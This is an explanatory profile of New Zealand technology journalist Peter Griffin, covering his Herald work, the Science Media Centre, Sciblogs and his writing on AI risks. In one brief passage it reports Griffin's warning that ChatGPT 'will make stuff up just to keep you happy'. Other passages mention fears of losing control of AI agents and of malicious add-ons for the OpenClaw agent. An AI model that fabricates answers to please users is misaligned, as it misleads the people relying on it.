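# Peter Griffin, New Zealand technology and science journalist: his career and his views on AI

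## Who is Peter Griffin, and where has he worked?

Peter Griffin is a New Zealand journalist based in Wellington who has covered technology and science for more than 25 years. He was technology editor of the New Zealand Herald, then founded the Science Media Centre (SMC), which supplies reporters with expert comment on science in the news. He has also worked as a columnist, radio commentator and podcast host. Since late 2022 he has written regularly about AI, including the harm it might do and the rules he thinks governments should make for it.

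Griffin has appeared in or on several New Zealand media outlets with quite different audiences. Three belong to NZME: the New Zealand Herald, the country's largest daily newspaper; the talk station Newstalk ZB; and BusinessDesk, a subscription business news site that NZME bought in 2021. He has also appeared in the New Zealand Listener, a weekly current affairs and culture magazine that is more than 80 years old and published by Are Media, and on RNZ (Radio New Zealand), the state-owned and state-funded public broadcaster. Kete Books' *Peter Griffin*, an author page on a New Zealand books site, adds the news publisher Stuff.

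Griffin's reach is partly due to a lack of competition, since a specialist whom general newsrooms can call gets a lot of airtime when few others cover technology. In *Lack of local technology news damages industry* (2020), the technology journalist Bill Bennett argued that New Zealand no longer had a technology press of its own. When the local firm Catalyst Cloud launched a cheap data storage service, he wrote, no reputable New Zealand outlet covered it. The next day Microsoft announced a New Zealand cloud region, which was reported everywhere. Bennett accepted that Microsoft's was the bigger story, but complained that nobody in the country had the resources to report the smaller one.

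### Telecoms and gadgets at the Herald

Griffin's early Herald stories carry the byline "telecoms writer", and the big telecoms story of the time was slow, expensive broadband. In one report, apparently from 2003, he covered a promise by Telecom, the dominant phone company, to increase the number of households on its high-speed internet from about 36,000 to 100,000 by the end of the following year. He gave most of the report to critics. The head of the telecommunications users' association wanted lower prices and an end to data caps. A Sydney analyst calculated that meeting the target would only lift the share of New Zealanders with broadband from about 3% to 9%, and called it a disgrace. In another early feature, Griffin pointed out that New Zealand spent heavily on information technology for the size of its economy but ranked 20th for broadband uptake in the OECD, a group of mostly rich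 countries.

Griffin's term as technology editor had most likely ended by the middle of 2005. According to *Peter Griffin*, a short biography on the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, he held the job before he founded the SMC in 2008. But Peter Nowak wrote a farewell column in about the middle of 2006, after a year in the same post, and by then Griffin was filing columns and reviews from Wellington.

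From 2006 he kept a blog, Griffin's Gadgets, where he reposted his published work and added material that had never gone online. It is a good place to see what the job involved.

In June 2007, Griffin reposted a report under the title *Reviews*. Freeview, a new free-to-air satellite television service, had admitted to a "stuff-up" with its flagship set-top box, and Griffin tested both official models, which cost $299 each. The Hills box tuned itself and worked, but the Zinwell could not find channels 3 and 4, even after he repeated the set-up several times, rang the service agent and followed emailed instructions for manual tuning. The agent wrote in the email that any remaining trouble would be due to the satellite dish, which a professional would have to realign. Griffin disagreed, because the Hills box and his Sky receiver used the same satellite and picked up every channel. He concluded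 that his Zinwell had missed the software update that was supposed to fix the launch faults. He gave the Hills box seven out of ten and the Zinwell five, and complained that hardware this common around the world ought to be cheaper and work from the start.

His columns for the Herald on Sunday, the Herald's weekend sister paper, were looser. In one posted the same week, he described a plan by the European Space Agency and a Russian institute to shut six volunteers in a set of metal compartments and simulate a flight to Mars. The simulated round trip would last 520 days, in about 200 square metres of living space. Griffin explained that the agencies needed to know whether a crew could stand each other's company for so long, and how confinement would affect their sleep, mood and ability to perform complicated tasks. He also imagined the experiment turning into an episode of *Big Brother*, and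 closed by asking who wanted to be the first New Zealander to pretend to go to Mars.

Griffin could be blunt about companies. He attended a Telecom earnings briefing in 2006 and, in a set of posts that opens with *Google Writely sets standard for bloggers*, wondered how the senior executives still had their jobs. The government had just ordered Telecom to open its copper lines to competitors, and the company had lost $3 billion in market value in the months around that decision. He called Telecom's handling of regulation "unforgivable", but also asked who would replace the executives and whether anyone else's judgement would have been better.

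The pay was poor. In March 2007 Microsoft's public relations firm accidentally emailed a *Wired* reporter its confidential notes on how to handle him. Griffin read the notes, which showed how much research went into a *Wired* feature, with some envy. In a run of posts headed *Apple Takes a Slice Off* (2007), he wrote that reporters in New Zealand could not do that much research on 40 cents a word. He guessed that the American earned more than a US dollar a word, so one long article might pay for a month's work. At the New Zealand rate, a 5,000-word feature would bring in $2,000. That helps to explain why Griffin's output from those years is mostly short and why he wrote for so many editors at once.

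Some of the predictions Griffin made as a technology columnist can now be checked. In August 2006 he praised Writely, a browser-based word processor that Google had recently bought, especially for letting several people edit a document at the same time. He thought a desktop version could challenge Microsoft Word. Google turned Writely into Google Docs, which did challenge Word, but from the browser. Griffin was less accurate about Econet, a company that planned to open a third mobile network and win customers on price. Two big operators already held the market and 96% of people had a mobile phone, so he doubted Econet would succeed unless it offered something the other two did not. It launched in 2009 as 2degrees and became the country's third network.

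He also told readers in July 2006 that they might be able to replace wired broadband with wireless within a couple of years. When he later gave up his own home phone, as he recounts in *Cutting the landline*, he switched to "naked DSL", which is broadband over the same copper wire without the phone service. None of these predictions was foolish, and he usually hedged, but he was better at seeing what a product was good for than at predicting how a market would develop. In a 2007 column, he concluded that the new social websites had substance but said it was hard to predict where they would lead.

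### From gadgets to platforms

In May 2007 Griffin began blogging every day for the Herald's technology website, and his own blog suffered as a result. He was also writing features for the business magazine *Idealog* and talking about technology on *This Way Up*, an RNZ programme. The radio work lasted longer than most of the rest. The items on RNZ's *Peter Griffin* page for about 2008 and 2009 are mainly consumer advice: whether gold-plated HDMI cables make any difference, which digital television box to choose, and whether to switch to 2degrees, which he had earlier doubted.

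He ran the SMC from 2008 to 2018, and founded and edited Sciblogs, its network of science blogs. He kept broadcasting during those years, and by January 2011 RNZ was introducing him as its science and technology correspondent. In 2012 he went to the United States on a Fulbright-Harkness fellowship to study centres of public interest journalism.

His subjects changed over the decade. The slots RNZ lists for 2013 and January 2014 still include smart televisions and 4G phones, but also Bitcoin, a United Nations resolution on digital privacy, one woman's fight to get intimate photos of herself taken offline, and a law obliging phone companies to intercept calls and emails for the police. His written pieces for RNZ moved further from gadgets towards public issues. In 2018 he watched ten hours of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress and wrote up what he had learned. When Facebook said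 it would ban white supremacy from its platform after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, he asked whether the company was willing and able to do it. By then he was writing about what large technology companies do to a society and who can make them stop, which is closely related to his later writing on AI.

The New Zealand Listener says Griffin's technology column began in 2011. The column stopped in April 2020 when Bauer Media, the German group that then owned the magazine, closed its whole New Zealand operation. Bennett listed the loss of Griffin's "excellent regular features" among the damage. Bauer later sold the Listener, and Griffin resumed writing for it after it returned to print.

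By the end of 2022 he also had a column at BusinessDesk and another, Griffin on Tech, on the Techblog of IT Professionals New Zealand, the professional body for the country's IT workers. *The Business of Tech*, a weekly BusinessDesk podcast, followed in 2023, and Kete Books describes him as its co-host. These audiences are narrower than his radio audience. But people who subscribe to a business site or belong to an IT association often decide what software an organisation buys, and he tells them to be careful with it.

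### The Rocket Lab book

Griffin wrote *The Launch of Rocket Lab*, a 300-page illustrated history of the rocket company founded by Sir Peter Beck. HarperCollins published it in New Zealand on 27 October 2025, and an American edition from Blackwell & Ruth followed in November. Kete Books lists Griffin as the only author, although it runs his biography together with Beck's, which could make them look like co-authors. Casey Suire, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society, credits Beck with the introduction.

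Rocket Lab supported the book's publication, so it is not an independent investigation of the company. The Space Review's *The Launch of Rocket Lab*, a broadly friendly review, found good stories in it. In one, Beck empties a sack of bouncy balls over a boardroom table in front of potential investors in 2014, to make the point that each ball was a satellite waiting for a launch and worth $5–7 million. The review also notes that the book exaggerates the company's role. The section on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft that Rocket Lab sent to the Moon, suggests that Rocket Lab ran the entire mission. Terran Orbital built the spacecraft and Advanced Space owns and operates it, but the book barely mentions either company. Rocket Lab's support for the book matters when using Griffin as a source on the company, but it has no obvious bearing on what he writes about AI.

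### The turn to AI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but Griffin's beat did not immediately change. None of the headlines on BusinessDesk's *Peter Griffin* page from the weeks around that New Year mentions AI. They are about the *Avatar* sequel, the bad year at Facebook and Twitter, the best technology books, and his five predictions for 2023.

The change is clear in his radio work. RNZ's *Peter Griffin* page lists fifteen items between early 2023 and about March 2024, and at least seven are about AI. The first of these is about a tool for catching students who cheat with ChatGPT. Later ones cover the open letter in which Elon Musk and others asked for a pause in AI development, Meta's decision to give away a rival to ChatGPT, and fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift. The five items before those fifteen are about luggage trackers, a methane-sensing satellite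 (twice), the thirtieth birthday of the text message and the exodus from Twitter.

Most of those stories were about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. When OpenAI's board sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back within days, Griffin went on RNZ to explain the affair. OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work.

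Developers have since shifted their attention from generative AI to more independent systems called AI agents, according to Gleason's (2026) explainer for The Spinoff, *Should we really be worried about AI ending humankind?* An agent carries out tasks by using software itself, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. Gleason also reports the fear that people could lose control of agents.

Griffin still writes about his older interests. In his New Zealand Listener columns from late 2024, he asks whether ChatGPT's new search function could kill Google, and looks at the nuclear power that technology companies are backing because renewable energy cannot meet AI's demand for electricity. He also returns to the subject he started with, in a column on how much fast broadband has added to the New Zealand economy.

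## What did he build at the Science Media Centre and Sciblogs?

Griffin became the first manager of the Science Media Centre (SMC) in 2008, and his job changed from writing stories to helping other reporters write theirs. The Ministry of Research, Science and Technology had announced a three-year trial of a media centre to interest more New Zealanders in science. According to the SMC's *About* page, the ministry invited bids to run it and chose the Royal Society of New Zealand, the national academy of sciences. The SMC opened on 1 July 2008 in a back room of the Royal Society's building.

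Public money still pays for most of the SMC's work. In 2020 the centre had four staff and cost about $1 million a year, of which the government paid $713,000 and the Royal Society most of the rest. Those figures come from *Evaluation of the Science Media Centre* (2020), a review by MartinJenkins, a consulting firm that the government hired. The Royal Society hosts the SMC, but the SMC makes its own editorial decisions.

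The New Zealand centre took its basic method from Britain's Science Media Centre, which opened in London in 2002. When a science story breaks or new research appears, staff connect journalists directly with experts. *Where science meets the headlines* (Priestley and Herbulock, 2018) explains why New Zealand could not copy the whole model. The British centre worked mainly with a press corps in the capital, while New Zealand had few specialist science reporters, and its journalists changed jobs often because of constant restructuring. Griffin's team therefore had to be useful to general reporters, many of whom avoided science. In *A convenient consensus*, a blog post from the SMC's first month, Karl du Fresne (2008) called most New Zealand journalists "notoriously science-shy" and included himself.

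### How an Expert Reaction works

The SMC's best-known product is the Expert Reaction, a set of short comments from researchers on one story. It usually begins with a news event or a paper that a journal is about to publish. Journals often give reporters a paper some days early under an embargo, meaning nobody may report it before an agreed time. SMC staff look for experts on the subject, ask them for comments, and send the comments to newsrooms together, with each expert's name and position.

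Experts have time to read a paper while it is under embargo, but they have very little time to prepare comments on breaking news. When a landslip blocked the main highway out of Wellington one afternoon in July 2017, Griffin posted experts' comments the same day, while commuters were still facing delays. A longer set of questions and answers followed the next day.

By 2020, staff at the Science Media Centre (SMC) could choose from 8,113 researchers in its database, which also held 584 journalists. The SMC's Science Media SAVVY workshops, which began in 2013, train researchers to deal with reporters. In its 2018 survey, 92% of the researchers who replied said they would be likely to respond if a journalist asked about their work, but only 75% said they would feel confident.

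For example, when Rocket Lab first reached orbit on 21 January 2018, during Griffin's last months in charge, he posted the Science Media Centre's *Rocket Lab successful launch and payload deployment* the same day. It included comments from five people: two physicists at the University of Auckland, the director of a space institute at the University of Leicester in Britain, and two people who had held senior jobs at United Launch Alliance, the American launch company that Lockheed Martin and Boeing jointly own. A note at the top invited reporters to use the comments in their stories or to contact the experts for interviews.

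The comments gave reporters some useful context. Richard Easther of Auckland said New Zealand was one of only a dozen countries to have built and launched such a rocket, and his colleague Nicholas Rattenbury pointed out that Rocket Lab had managed it on the second attempt. Kris Walsh, one of the two Americans from the launch industry, cautioned that she could not tell from the webcast whether one or all three of the satellites had reached orbit. Otherwise the comments were mostly congratulations, and none offered a sceptical view of the company.

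The news site Scoop, which publishes press releases as well as journalism, ran the document as issued under the heading *SMC Alert*. RNZ interviewed Walsh on its breakfast programme the next morning. The timing suggests the alert helped, though RNZ may have found her some other way. RNZ's online summary of the interview, *Rocket Lab Electron reaches orbit from Mahia launch* (2018), calls her a former NASA launch programmes manager, but the SMC had described her as Boeing's former director of NASA launch programmes.

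### Do the quotes replace reporting?

Critics of science media centres, especially the British one, worry that hurried reporters will paste in ready-made quotes without ringing anyone. If many newsrooms do this, a small office ends up choosing who speaks in much of the country's science coverage. Its choices may also favour institutions. The SMC depends on money from the government and the Royal Society, and many of the people it quotes work for universities and research institutes, which have reputations to protect.

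Du Fresne raised the worry about institutions less than three weeks after the SMC opened. The top item on its website gave three experts' reactions to a Royal Society statement on climate change. All three welcomed the statement, which also fitted government policy, and du Fresne thought a state-funded service should have included someone who disagreed. His example was poor because no large body of reputable scientific opinion disputed mainstream climate science, though he believed one did, and adding a dissenter would have misled readers about the evidence. A stronger complaint would have been that the SMC, which the Royal Society ran, had picked the experts who assessed the Royal Society's own statement.

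Griffin answered a related complaint in an undated comment on the blog site Public Address. He wrote that journalists had at first expected the SMC to compete with them, but that it did everything with the media and gave no outlet exclusive material. He called this "growing the pie, not taking a slice from it". That is a fair answer to the fear of competition, but it does not address copying, because newsrooms that all receive the same comments can more easily run the same quotes.

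MartinJenkins offers a better defence. The firm gathered the views of 40 people and concluded that the SMC had helped improve the quality, breadth and depth of science reporting without becoming a gatekeeper. Some journalists and scientists who met through the SMC continued to deal with each other directly. Reporters could quote an Expert Reaction verbatim, or use it to find a story idea or someone to interview. But MartinJenkins said the SMC needed to be clearer about how it decides what is newsworthy, and some interviewees wanted more social science and more Māori research.

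The SMC's own surveys are very favourable. In 2018, 98% of the media professionals who replied agreed that it was useful to the New Zealand media, and 89% that it had an impact on science coverage. In a more recent survey, according to the Science Media Centre, almost 90% of both journalists and researchers saw it as independent. But few people reply. The response rate among media professionals fell from 21% in 2018 to 15% in 2020, and Science Media Centre's *SMC 2025 evaluation survey summary* (2025) puts it at 12%, or 128 of 1,027 people. For that survey, the SMC invited only people who had received its alerts, sent it a query or attended a workshop. Journalists who dislike the service are probably underrepresented. MartinJenkins had a similar problem, and acknowledged that most of its interviewees were engaged users.

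None of these figures measures copying. The SMC has counted more than 12,000 news reports containing comment it supplied. Scimex, the research news site that the SMC runs with its Australian counterpart, presents this total as a success, but a critic could read it as a sign of dependence. Settling the matter would require comparing published stories with the comments the SMC sent out, and counting how many reporters had also found their own source. MartinJenkins instead worked from interviews, surveys, databases and documents.

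Reliance on supplied quotes is probably a less serious problem in New Zealand than in Britain. A newspaper with its own science correspondent loses some of its own reporting if the correspondent stops calling scientists. Many New Zealand newsrooms had no science correspondent, so without a supplied quote they would likely have run a story with no scientist in it, or no story at all.

### Sciblogs

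Griffin told *The Taranaki Daily News* in 2010 that the SMC kept meeting scientists who wanted to communicate with the public but were not comfortable giving interviews. He and Aimee Whitcroft founded Sciblogs, modelled on the American network ScienceBlogs, so that these scientists could write regularly about their own fields and explain more than a short quote in a news story allows.

Sciblogs launched with 26 bloggers, according to the Science Media Centre's notice of 30 September 2009, *NZ's largest science blog network goes live*. Griffin gave the launch date as 1 October and the number as 27 in an interview with the science blogger Coturnix (2010), *Scienceblogging*. Some of the writers already had a following, such as Alison Campbell of BioBlog and Gareth Renowden, a journalist who wrote about climate change on Hot Topic. Others were new to the network, including the climate scientist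 Andy Reisinger and the physicist Shaun Hendy.

Griffin and Whitcroft managed Sciblogs, but contributors had full editorial control of their own blogs. In an Expert Reaction, by contrast, SMC staff choose the story and scientists respond to it. Just under half of the bloggers also posted the same material on their own websites, which split readers' comments between two places.

After a year Sciblogs had 30 bloggers and about 39,000 visits a month, a small audience for a national site. But some readers were journalists looking for story ideas, and several bloggers began to appear in the media as a result. Sciblogs also had a joint venture with the New Zealand Herald, Griffin's old paper. He moved his blog, Griffin's Gadgets, to the network, where it was one of the top blogs.

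ScienceBlogs damaged itself in 2010 by giving PepsiCo a blog. Griffin told Coturnix that the affair was a reminder of how fragile trust is online. Sciblogs also hosted institutional blogs, from the Antarctic Research Centre and Genetics Otago, but neither was selling a product.

Sciblogs lasted until June 2022. By then, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Sciblogs*, the number of contributors had dwindled, and scientists could reach the public through social media or write for newer outlets such as The Conversation and The Spinoff. The library archived the 41 remaining blogs. Several Sciblogs contributors, including Hendy and the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles, became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic.

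### Money for reporting

Griffin used his Fulbright-Harkness fellowship to see how American non-profit newsrooms paid journalists to spend weeks on a story, which neither Sciblogs nor the Expert Reactions did. He had just returned from two months of visits when he took readers' questions for NBR's *ASK ME ANYTHING* (2013) in March of that year. He visited organisations including ProPublica and the Center for Public Integrity, which use donations to pay for investigations that commercial newsrooms struggle to afford.

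These organisations reach a large audience by working with established media. Scoop's *Issue 216 1* (2013), a copy of the SMC's newsletter, reports that some had broken award-winning stories on science, health and the environment in partnership with mainstream outlets. Griffin thought a New Zealand non-profit would have to do the same. In a comment on Public Address about a journalist's plan to start one, he said it would never match the audience of Stuff or the state-owned broadcaster TVNZ, so it would need to partner with them.

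Griffin (2014), in *Big news in a small country*, was more doubtful about funding. He concluded that the American model was unlikely to work in New Zealand, where little philanthropic money goes to the media. But he thought parts of it, combined with crowdfunding and clever use of technology, could support one national newsroom.

After the trip, Griffin volunteered to help set up the Scoop Foundation Project, another attempt at public interest journalism. In an announcement carried by Pacific Media Watch, the project's organisers called the SMC the country's only example so far of "independently/philanthropically funded journalism". That description was generous, since the government provided most of the SMC's funding and its staff supplied material to reporters rather than reporting themselves.

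The Aotearoa New Zealand Science Journalism Fund, which opened in June 2017, paid for reporting on a very small scale. Rebecca Priestley, a science writer and academic at Victoria University of Wellington, set it up in association with the SMC. Professional journalists, including freelancers, could apply for between $500 and $10,000, according to the university's *New Zealand's first fund for science journalism* (2017). The stories would appear in existing outlets, so the fund did not need to find its own audience.

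The first round of grants attracted twenty applications and split $20,000 among six projects. The Science Media Centre's *$20,000 in grants awarded to science journalism projects* lists $3,680 for Eloise Gibson to write a single climate article for Newsroom. At 40 cents a word, the rate Griffin had complained about in 2007, she would have had to write 9,200 words to earn as much. The second round supported five projects, and the Centre's *New round of science journalism projects awarded* lists $3,000 for Kirsty Johnston of the Herald to look at the ethics of predictive risk tools.

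The worry about institutions applies to this fund too. The Deep South National Science Challenge, a climate research programme, paid for the first round's climate stories, and the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini paid for those on controversial technologies. The judges who chose the winners included people from two universities and GNS Science, a state-owned research institute. Still, the money went to reporters, who could then do more than quote a press release. The fund continued after Griffin left the SMC, and Scoop reported that it had completed six rounds by 2020.

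In *Introducing the SMC's new director*, Griffin (2018) named Dacia Herbulock as his successor from 26 March that year. Herbulock, who had made documentaries and worked as a radio journalist at RNZ, had been with the SMC since it started. She was its senior media adviser and ran the SAVVY workshops. In 2021 the Royal Society won the contract to host the SMC until June 2027. Griffin returned to full-time journalism and has since quoted the SMC's expert comments in his columns, including on AI policy.

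## What dangers does he see in AI?

Griffin mostly worries about AI harms that people can already see or that he expects within a few years. He has written about fake images, chatbots that make things up, lost office jobs and government decisions that nobody can explain. He once named autonomous weapons as his worst fear. He has also mentioned the idea that a superintelligent AI could end humanity, but mainly as something certain experts fear. He likes using AI, and often praises a product and warns about it in the same article.

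### Before ChatGPT

Griffin gave some of his earliest comments on the subject to the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, which published them alongside his article on AI and Hollywood's ageing film stars. The comments are undated, but he probably wrote them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because his favourite AI project "at the moment" was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

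He called GPT-3 "slightly scary" because it was so powerful, but added that it could help people make sense of the flood of information. His worst AI nightmare was autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose their own targets, because it would give machines the power to decide who to kill. He was too hopeful in thinking that many countries had committed to a moratorium. Many governments had called for a ban, but no international moratorium was in force.

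Griffin also said AI should be "augmented intelligence", used mainly to help people do things. He hoped that by 2030 a digital secretary would make his calls, answer his emails and pay his bills. It would need access to his correspondence and bank account, but he did not mention that as a danger until years later.

In May 2022 Griffin wrote *The transhuman condition*, a Listener feature about technologies that might lengthen people's lives, beat disease and make them "superintelligent" (Griffin, 2022). He began with a trip to San Francisco shortly before the pandemic, where he and hundreds of others watched an IBM computer debate a human champion, Harish Natarajan. The question under the headline was whether people could keep their humanity while enhancing themselves, which is a different worry from losing control of a machine.

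### Losing his job to a chatbot

Griffin thought ChatGPT might soon put him out of a job, a prospect he called terrifying. In *Out of the bag*, a Listener feature from March 2023, he wrote that he had spent a couple of days experimenting with the chatbot the previous December and had come away with "a sense of dread" (Griffin, 2023). ChatGPT could produce a complete article in seconds, and he had made his living from writing for more than 20 years.

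That fear was premature in his own case, since he was still writing for the Listener, BusinessDesk and IT Professionals New Zealand in mid-2025. But he had reason to be nervous, because chatbots can most easily imitate short, quick pieces like many he wrote early in his career.

He sounded calmer within weeks. In *ChatGPT leaves digital voice assistants like Siri and Alexa looking dumb*, Griffin (2023) compared the chatbot with the Google speakers he used at home to play music and control the lights. Voice assistants recognise a long but limited list of requests and often have no answer. ChatGPT can respond to almost anything, but Griffin warned that it "will make stuff up just to keep you happy", so its answers need thorough fact-checking. He still found it "incredible" at producing sensible and even funny replies. He expected technology companies to rush conversational AI into their speakers,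 and thought speech would add new errors, particularly with New Zealand accents.

BusinessDesk also published a pair of articles on the benefits and dangers of generative AI, but these are not evidence of Griffin's views. Ben Moore wrote both *Promises and perils of the new AI* and its sequel, *Will the future of AI deliver us Skynet or the keys to a digital utopia?*

### Errors, fakes and black boxes

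Griffin's fullest list of dangers is in a Listener feature from early 2024. The NZ Herald has the whole text online without a byline, but the magazine published it under his name in the issue of 10–16 February, as Griffin (2024), in *What's the wAIt?*

He wrote that there had been plenty of evidence of generative AI's dark side over the previous year. Chatbots had invented facts and repeated errors and biased views. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or videos of real people, had begun to spread. People had put private information into chatbots and exposed it to other users. He asked whether technology companies were overlooking safety in the race to release new features first. He noted that OpenAI had recently signed a deal with the Pentagon and quietly softened its ban on military uses of its AI.

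Griffin's most specific concern was about governments using AI. He wrote that the most powerful AI systems are "black boxes" from companies such as OpenAI, which reveal little about how the systems produce an answer. He found this alarming when public agencies use them to help decide who is eligible for a service. He gave the example of Britain, where the government was using AI to vet welfare claims despite concerns about bias. The British information commissioner, John Edwards, had warned the government that it risked contempt of court if it was not more open about how it used AI to make decisions.

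Some of the feature's strongest warnings came from Frith Tweedie, a responsible AI consultant whom Griffin interviewed. She said that deploying AI hastily could lead to disaster and that businesses ignored the problems at their peril. She wanted organisations to assess the likely impact of an AI system before using it, and to scrutinise suppliers whose products they did not fully understand.

Griffin reported that experts expected AI to replace up to 40% of workers' functions, especially in offices. He listed law, finance, administration, software development and marketing as likely targets. He did not name the experts, and the 40% refers to the work people do, not the number of workers replaced.

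But he also worried that New Zealand would use too little AI. The country's productivity was already low, and he thought it could fall further behind other rich countries if its businesses stayed slow to adopt the technology. He quoted a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade, while the consulting firm McKinsey estimated a gain of between 0.1% and 0.6% a year. If the low end of McKinsey's range is right, the country would lose little productivity by waiting a year or two to sort out the problems.

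He was also happy with Google's assistant, writing that it had "radically changed" how he found information in the thousands of articles stored in his online files.

Griffin returned to similar harms in 2025, though he left much of the criticism to others. His guest on that year's last episode of his podcast, *The Business of Tech*, was Pat Pilcher, a Wellington consumer technology reviewer. In his notes for the episode, Griffin quotes Pilcher on the "AI slop" filling social media and on very realistic video generators arriving before an election. Pilcher thought the public was not nearly sceptical enough. Griffin also describes him as an enthusiastic user of generative AI, so the two have similar positions.

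In May 2025 Griffin wrote a New Zealand Listener column about Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's plan for AI friends. The headline called Zuckerberg the wrong person to supply friends to the lonely, and the subheading raised the possibility that such bots are part of a "loneliness economy". Four weeks later Griffin recommended NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, as "actually useful".

### How far away is AGI?

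In the 2024 feature, Griffin wrote that AI was "still a world away from human-level thinking", by which he meant artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that some experts fear AGI could create a superintelligence "that spells the end for humanity", but he did not say whether he shared that fear.

His judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of February 2024. He reported that OpenAI was said to have a new model that could do primary-school mathematics, which experts saw as a major step. He also quoted the robotics scientist Rodney Brooks, who warned that another "AI winter", a long slump in progress and investment, might come soon.

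No such winter came. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and AGI would have to cover much more. But Griffin's phrase "a world away" no longer describes the gap, and it was poor guidance for readers who took it to mean that they could leave the question for later.

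The New Zealand Listener's *Big tech's AI race hits a steep hill* (January 2025) took the danger more seriously. The column has no named author, so Griffin may or may not have written it. The writer thought that making models bigger might be producing smaller gains, and called a slowdown "no bad thing" because experts such as the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton feared that powerful AI threatened humanity's existence. A pause would give governments time to work out how to regulate AI, but METR's figures show that progress did not pause.

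### Software that acts by itself

Griffin was quicker to see the importance of AI agents. In early 2024 he told Listener readers that developers were building these "supercharged chatbots", presenting them mainly as a way to get rid of dull office work.

Griffin was still enthusiastic in July 2025, when he interviewed J.D. Trask, a Wellington entrepreneur who had just launched Autohive, a service that lets people build AI agents without writing code. Griffin took his title, *Bigger than the internet*, from Trask, who remembered thinking that AI would be a bigger revolution than the internet. Trask was a founder describing the market for his own product, and Griffin did not endorse the comparison in his notes.

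In that week's Griffin on Tech column, *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out*, he said he had really enjoyed the conversation and passed on some of Trask's advice, such as trying to automate one monotonous task that takes an hour or more a week. Earlier in the column he had complained that the government's new AI strategy contained essentially nothing about retraining workers or planning for the jobs that agents would displace. He also complained that small businesses were adopting AI too slowly. A country could speed up adoption and also help the people who lose work as a result, but Griffin did not say what that help should be.

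By February 2026 he was paying more attention to what could go wrong with the agents themselves. That month he talked on his podcast with Mike Hall, a software developer who runs an AI company, about OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and other services. OpenClaw checks every minute for anything it should do, and can write new code if a task requires it. Griffin wrote in his notes that AI was starting to behave like "something closer to a digital co-worker".

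OpenClaw is close to the digital secretary he had wished for, but he warned that running it on a personal computer "can expose your entire digital life". He wrote that users therefore need to limit what it is allowed to do and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot spread. He was also concerned that some "skills", the add-ons that volunteers write and any copy of OpenClaw can download, might contain malicious software. These are ordinary computer security problems, made worse because the program acts without waiting for permission. In his notes, he does not mention the possibility that an agent might work against its owner without any outside attacker.

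Two of Griffin's guests in early 2026 worked for Microsoft. In January, Sarah Carney, Microsoft's national chief technology officer, discussed a survey of 4,000 business leaders by the research firm IDC. IDC classed only 8% of companies in Australia and New Zealand as leaders in adopting AI, compared with 22% worldwide. Griffin opened the episode by asking whether New Zealand firms were moving so slowly that they would perform poorly for a decade. The question is fair, though Microsoft sells the products those firms would be buying.

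In March he interviewed Steve Sweetman, a New Zealander at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Sweetman's team decides which AI models the company will offer on Foundry, a service that gives customers access to more than 10,000 models. Sweetman told Griffin that Microsoft tests outside models before offering them and has turned down popular ones that did not meet its safety standard. In his episode notes, Griffin does not name the rejected models or explain the standard, so a reader cannot tell how strict it is. He ends the notes with thanks "to Microsoft for hosting me in Redmond". He was right to disclose this, because the episode gives a flattering picture of how the company handles risk.

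Trask and Hall run AI businesses, so they, like the guests from Microsoft, have something to sell. They know how the technology works, which makes them useful to interview, but they also have a commercial reason to describe its dangers as manageable.

### Drones and satellites

Griffin returned to the subject of war in December 2025, when he spoke to Andrew Shelley, an economist who trains drone operators. He wrote in his notes that drones had gone from hobbyists' toys to "decisive tools of war". Shelley described a small drone in Ukraine that flew past a Russian jamming vehicle and hit the armoured vehicle in front of it. The drone trailed a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, so it did not need a radio signal that the Russians could block.

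The cable lets a human pilot keep control, so this is not the kind of weapon Griffin had described as his nightmare. Jamming, however, gives armies a reason to want drones that can find a target without a pilot. Shelley described a peaceful use of that ability by a Christchurch company, which makes large agricultural drones that can identify wilding pines, an invasive pest in New Zealand, and spray each tree with a little herbicide.

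A May 2026 episode of BusinessDesk's *The Business of Tech* covered *Space Mafia*, by Wellington AI governance specialist Andreas Hamberger. The book is about companies' plans to run AI on satellites and in orbiting data centres. In the notes on the show's page, Griffin summarises Hamberger's argument that orbit could become a place to escape the law. A company might process stolen data there, or generate "kill lists", and it would be unclear which country's courts could stop it. Hamberger also sees benefits, such as spotting tsunamis and tracking major polluters in real time.

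Hamberger says existing laws are nowhere near ready. Griffin himself says that AI in orbit could change defence, disaster response and the balance of power. He also points out that how much investors valued Elon Musk's SpaceX would depend largely on whether they believed in its plans for data centres in space.

### AI in government offices

Griffin's 2024 worry about black boxes came up in New Zealand in April 2026, when he interviewed his BusinessDesk colleague Cécile Meier. She had used official information requests to find out how government agencies were using AI. Some of the results were good. Police had cut the time to process a less serious case from 8–10 minutes to as little as 1–3, and estimated that this saved 18,000 hours and about $1 million a year.

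But agencies were largely measuring their own success, often with help from the companies that sold them the software, and paid little attention to error rates or the effect on citizens. AI tools also had trouble with the Māori language and Māori legal concepts, and some public servants were using banned tools on their own devices. Griffin concluded that AI was "quietly rewiring the state", often without the scrutiny it deserved. Meier's findings support him and are better evidence than his British example because they concern the agencies his audience deals with.

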